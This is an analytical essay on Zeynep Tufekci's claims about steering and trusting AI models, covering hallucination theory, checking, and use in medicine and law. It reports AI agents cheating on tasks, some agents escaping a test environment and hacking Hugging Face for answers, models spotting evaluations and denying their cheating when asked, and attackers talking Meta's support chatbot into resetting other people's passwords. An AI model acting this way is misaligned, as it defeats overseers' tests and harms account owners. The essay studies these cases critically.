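In May 2025 Tufekci warned that one engineer could change what millions of people believe, and in July she wrote that nobody can control these models. Both can be true, because a change can be easy to make and affect many people, yet still have effects its author did not want. xAI and OpenAI both made changes like this and did not get the behaviour they wanted. Three lines of English altered Grok's replies on a network with 600 million users. A new set of reward signals changed how ChatGPT spoke to its users, who numbered 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

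This imprecision is a serious problem for safety but not much of an obstacle to propaganda. A company that wants its chatbot never to encourage a suicidal user cannot accept even one failure in ten thousand, but someone who wants to sway public opinion can tolerate a chatbot that takes the preferred line in seven answers out of ten and rambles in the others.

Tufekci's examples also come from a biased sample. They are all scandals, and successful steering doesn't cause scandals, so they make steering look clumsier than it is. The South Africa replies became famous because they appeared under posts about baseball. If the instruction had only slanted answers to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have noticed, and the episode might never have reached a newspaper column.

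### The case against her

Developers reversed most of these failures quickly. In February 2025, xAI removed the prompt line that protected Musk and Trump as soon as users spotted it, and its co-founder Igor Babuschkin said "the system is working as it should", according to Fortune (2025). The old instructions behind MechaHitler were live for 16 hours. Google took about three weeks to pause Gemini's pictures of people, and it did so by disabling the feature rather than steering it. But OpenAI's rewrite of the system prompt worked roughly as intended, reducing much of ChatGPT's flattery within days, before the company had restored the earlier model.

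Users can also undo a developer's steering on purpose, and no company has shown that its safeguards will hold against every jailbreak. Tufekci's example is a dispute over two Anthropic models, Mythos and its more restricted version, Fable. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable on 9 June 2026 and that three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. The government acted after Amazon reported a possible jailbreak. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it cut off everyone. The company argued that no guardrail is insurmountable, which Tufekci said "is exactly the point."

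Her reply is a good answer to anyone who promises perfect control, but it doesn't address how often the safeguards held. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, the day after her essay appeared. According to Platformer, the government lifted the ban because the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", which is a commitment to monitoring and repair rather than to perfect control.

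In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested how far instructions could reduce cheating by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, using three versions of the prompt. Without any instruction against cheating, the models cheated 33.0 per cent of the time. With the strictest instruction, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent. Kouremetis stresses that the models "cheated anyway", but the instruction removed about three quarters of the cheating. Instructions were still an imprecise way to steer the models, because in four of them an instruction against cheating made it more common.

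Models also differ widely from one another. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work in 25 scenarios. Agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files and deleted one that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. All three are language models, so the technology alone cannot explain a nearly eightyfold difference. Much of it presumably comes from how developers train them.

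Even at the best rate, 0.8 per cent of tasks, an agent that does a hundred tasks has about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). OpenAI also lost control of some of its agents that year, despite its low score. In July 2026, a group of them broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) recounts.

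Tests may also make models look better behaved than they are. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had caught five leading models cheating on cybersecurity tasks that summer, and that most of them would not admit it when asked. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, but a model can recognise the general look of a test without having seen its questions. Some of the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent could therefore come from differences in how readily models spot a test, but the published rates do not show how much.

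## Reliability, checking and high-stakes work

An employer can tolerate a model that occasionally misbehaves if something catches its mistakes before they do harm. Tufekci's essay of 30 June 2026 is about the many jobs where she thinks nothing catches them in time.

### The argument of June 2026

The essay opens with Meta, which had just begun selling companies an AI system that handles sales, customer service and scheduling without human staff. Tufekci gives three examples of what that future might look like. The Oman Observer printed only one of them, but a forum post, *AI is not coming for your job. Probably*, preserves the others. Scammers talked Meta's support chatbot into giving them more than 20,000 Instagram accounts. Air Canada's chatbot mistakenly promised a customer a refund, and the customer sued and won. McDonald's dropped a drive-through ordering bot after it had, among other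 things, added hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets to an order. Tufekci says these incidents did not come from coding errors.

Tufekci argues that because a language model can never test its own output unaided, a model doing a job will sometimes give a plausible wrong answer or let a user talk it into something foolish. Programmers have automatic tests to catch such mistakes, but she thinks most jobs lack them, including those of surgeons, customer service staff and fourth-grade teachers. In a passage that Simanaitis quotes, she says the remaining work needs "at least a bit of common sense", not a chatbot that can be "sweet-talked".

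Late in the essay she concedes that harnesses "could, in theory, make most human jobs work more like coding". This considerably narrows her claim that no upgrade will help, because the claim then applies only to a model working without a harness, and companies can choose to add one. She leaves open the empirical question of how many jobs a harness could cover, and how well.

She also treats each job as a single thing, although most jobs consist of many tasks, some of them easy to check. A customer service worker has to calm angry people, which no program can mark right or wrong. The same worker may have to confirm that a caller's email address matches the one on file. A program can do that by comparing two pieces of text, but Meta's system failed to make this comparison.

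### Instagram, Air Canada and McDonald's

In March 2026 Meta announced that its support chatbot would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. One video shows a hacker giving the chatbot someone else's username, asking it to link a new email address and promising to send the code. This prompt was a few plain sentences, though Tufekci writes of "carefully written prompts". Hackers took over accounts including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

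In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta says that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and blames "a bug in a separate code path". The system did not check whether the address a person gave belonged to the account, so it sent password reset links to strangers. The letter is dated 5 June, more than three weeks before Tufekci wrote that coding errors were not the cause.

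Meta was marketing AI agents to businesses that month, so it had a reason to blame the bug. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* still describes the chatbot as having been tricked, since it complied when people asked. But the hackers' own description fits Meta's explanation fairly well. Krebs on Security's *Hackers Used Meta’s AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports them saying that the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires further proof of identity. The chatbot was presumably just as easy to trick about those accounts, and a conventional check kept the hackers out.

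A web form with the same bug would also have sent the links. The main failure was therefore in the permissions, because Meta let a chatbot start a password reset without making sure that other code verified the owner. A human employee might have found the request odd, but people fall for such requests too. In July 2020 attackers tricked Twitter employees over the phone and took over accounts including Barack Obama's. The Instagram case is good evidence for Tufekci's practical point that a model should not be the final safeguard, but it is weak evidence for her explanation of the failure.

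Her figure is roughly right. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and which Meta discovered on 31 May. Meta calls its count for Nebraska an upper bound, because some of the people who reset passwords may have been the accounts' owners. The total is probably an upper bound too.

The other two systems may not have used large language models at all. The Air Canada customer, Jake Moffatt, consulted the chatbot in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. It answered that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but linked to a page with the opposite policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal noted that the airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. A scripted chatbot with an out-of-date answer could easily have made this mistake. McDonald's trial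 of automated ordering with IBM, which ended in 2024, also predates ChatGPT, since the work began in 2021. If both systems were conventional, their failures are evidence of poor customer service software and slightly weaken Tufekci's contrast between unpredictable language models and predictable rules.

### From failures to failure rates

Even a clear case of a language model failing would show only that such failures happen. Working out how often they happen requires the number of requests the model handled properly, and those don't go viral. Meta's notices do not give the number of people who used the chatbot to recover their own accounts. A fair comparison would also include how often human support staff hand an account to the wrong person.

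In an invented example, a model handles one million requests and gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong. A check that catches 95 per cent of these 1,000 errors leaves 50. If each error costs $5, the check reduces the losses from $5,000 to $250, but at two cents a request it costs $20,000, so the company would be better off without it. If each error costs $100,000, such as giving a patient the wrong drug, the same check reduces the losses from $100 million to $5 million and is well worth the $20,000.

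Fifty patients still get the wrong drug. Whether that is acceptable depends a lot on the alternative. If human staff made the same mistake in 0.2 per cent of cases and nobody checked their work, they would harm 2,000 patients.

The check also raises false alarms. If it flags 1 per cent of the correct answers, someone has to review about 10,900 cases, of which only 950 are real errors. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in more than 90 per cent of cases may well stop looking carefully.

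This arithmetic assumes that errors turn up at random, but attackers look for them. Once they had found the flaw in Meta's system, they could use it repeatedly, so an error rate measured on honest users would have been a poor guide. The arithmetic also assumes that the check is good at catching the errors this model makes. Some checks ask a model the same question several times and look for disagreement. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that these checks can miss consistent errors, such as when a model has absorbed a common human misconception.

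### Do language models have to hallucinate?

Some mathematics supports Tufekci's "never". In 2024 Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no computable model can answer every computable question correctly. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a world where new kinds of cases keep arising.

A more informative result comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They studied base models, meaning models before any fine-tuning or training from human feedback. Their proof compares writing valid statements with the easier task of recognising them. A base model can do the easier task because it assigns a probability to every statement, and anyone can set a cut-off and count the statements above it as valid. Suppose the model misjudges a share *m* of an even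 mixture of valid statements and random errors. Then when it writes statements of its own, the share that are wrong is at least

2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out at the cut-off. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ is usually small as well, since the training penalises a model for getting the overall probabilities wrong. If a birthday never appeared in the text, the model has no way of telling the right date from the others. Its *m* is then close to one half, and nearly every date it writes is wrong.

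Kalai and colleagues also show that the error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors, so Tufekci is right that cleaner data would not solve the problem. The version that Nature published in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds that recurring regularities such as grammar do not produce these unavoidable errors.

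But they also write that hallucinations "are inevitable only for base models". A program with a calculator and a list of known answers would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that no model will ever be 100 per cent accurate, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can decline to answer them.

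Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing largely because developers reward them for it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers simply right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

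*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. In the earlier invented example, a model gave Canberra a probability of 0.70. With a threshold of 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points, so answering "Canberra" has an expected score of 0.70 − 0.30 × 9 = −2, and the model should say it doesn't know. Under ordinary marking, the same guess has an expected score of 0.70.

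The scheme only works if the model can estimate fairly well how likely it is to be right. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Tufekci treats judging what is probable as a poor substitute for testing what is true, but a model whose probabilities match its accuracy can use them to help decide when not to answer.

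Developers can train models to use that signal. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and allowed them to answer "NA". The models made up an answer 33.6 per cent of the time overall, ranging from 0.5 per cent for gpt-5-nano to 92 per cent for a small Llama model. The larger gpt-5 did slightly worse than gpt-5-nano.

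However, all the species in that test were fake, so a model that answered "NA" to everything would have had a perfect score. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) makes the general point that a system can trivially avoid hallucination by never answering, and that the hard part is avoiding it while also guaranteeing correct answers to a large class of questions.

"Never" is therefore defensible if it means that a model useful across a wide range of subjects will always make some errors, but wrong if it means that a model cannot check its own work at all. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason at length, went through the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1, without any outside program to check the answer.

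### Proofs and open-ended work

AI systems produced much more impressive reasoning a few months after the essay. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof, had checked the result. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

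These proofs fit Tufekci's exception for verifiable work, but they are hard to square with her statement that language models "are not reasoning machines". Lean can reject a bad proof, but somebody or something has to come up with a good one. If a proof had a thousand steps and a model had an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be right throughout. Checking along the way would help a great deal, but it would not supply the central idea, which specialists had missed for a quarter of a century. Tufekci could reply that the model only searches for plausible steps and a checker filters them. But if that kind of search can settle famous open problems, an employer learns very little about what a model cannot do from hearing that the search is not reasoning.

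Her distinction between kinds of work has better support. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to improve quickly, and they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. The gap can widen while AI improves at both kinds of task, so it does not establish that open-ended work will stay out of reach.

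The boundary is blurred even in programming. A test covers only what its author thought of, and some models have learned to pass coding tests by cheating. Passing a test is good evidence that the code works, but the programmer still has to judge whether it was the right test.

### Medicine and the courts

In December 2025, Tufekci told radiologists at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America that AI would not replace them but would become a necessary adjunct to their work, according to Health Data Management's *A tech observer says we’re thinking about AI in the wrong way*. Her reason, which she also gave later in the essay, was that language models "don't have true or false built into their operating systems".

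Much radiology software is not a language model, so that explanation doesn't directly apply to it. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women tested software that recognises patterns in mammograms. The software sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and most others to one, whereas in standard practice two radiologists read every scan. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in 2026 that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. Radiologists remained involved, as Tufekci recommends, but earlier results from the trial showed that their reading workload fell by 44 per cent, so software used as an adjunct can still reduce the number of radiologists a hospital needs.

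A study from Kenya is more relevant to language models. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and others did not. The tool reviewed the clinician's notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Independent doctors then rated a sample of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The results are encouraging but not conclusive, because patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups and OpenAI helped to run the study.

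In the Kenyan clinics, the clinician did the job and the model checked it, which is the reverse of the arrangement Tufekci has in mind. A checker that is often wrong can still be useful, as long as it catches some errors the clinician would have missed and the clinician can dismiss its bad advice. This benefit doesn't require an automatic test of whether a diagnosis is right.

There is less field evidence about hallucination itself. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a literature review, included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies or model evaluations. The rest were mostly reviews and opinion.

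In law, Tufekci's main example is the invented case law that has turned up in court filings. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material, and it had several hundred entries by the end of 2025. That is enough to show a recurring problem, but the database only includes inventions that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI without incident. Invented cases are also poor examples of work that cannot be checked, because a program can look up whether a cited case exists. Lawyers who file them have mostly skipped this easy check. It is much harder to automate judging whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument.

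Tufekci is fairly optimistic about using AI for some legal work. According to Fulbright UK, she said in her June 2026 lecture that AI could be highly effective for wills, estate planning and insurance, with a professional double-checking the output outside the usual market rates. She thinks the obstacle is more cultural than technological, because this approach would mean breaking down the profession's licensing monopolies.

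### Her recommendations and the missing standard

Tufekci's most consistent recommendation is use by experts. In her July column on Grok, Tufekci (2025) wrote that the results can be "tremendously useful, especially at the hands of an expert", presumably because an expert is more likely to notice when they are wrong. The need for checking limits how much labour a model can save, since an expert saves no time if checking an answer takes as long as producing one.

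She also wants governments to require guardrails, and in the Fulbright lecture she noted that digital regulation has support from both parties in the United States. She warned against copying the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, because she thinks it treats a public problem as a matter of individual consent. She compared the problem to air pollution, which a person can't avoid by refusing consent. She urged people and organisations to resist companies that make AI compulsory on every digital platform.

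None of this settles how reliable a system has to be before someone may use it. Klenske (2025), in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI*, reports that Tufekci told the radiology meeting that "better than a human" was the wrong benchmark and that the question was whether a machine is "good enough to use at scale". That is a sensible way to predict which systems will spread, but a regulator deciding whether to allow one has to compare it with the people who do the work now. Her complaint that models skid into disaster "here and there" sets no threshold either, since surgeons also make disastrous mistakes. In the invented drug example, she would have to say whether a system that harms 50 patients may replace staff who would harm 2,000, and who should be held responsible for the harm to those 50.
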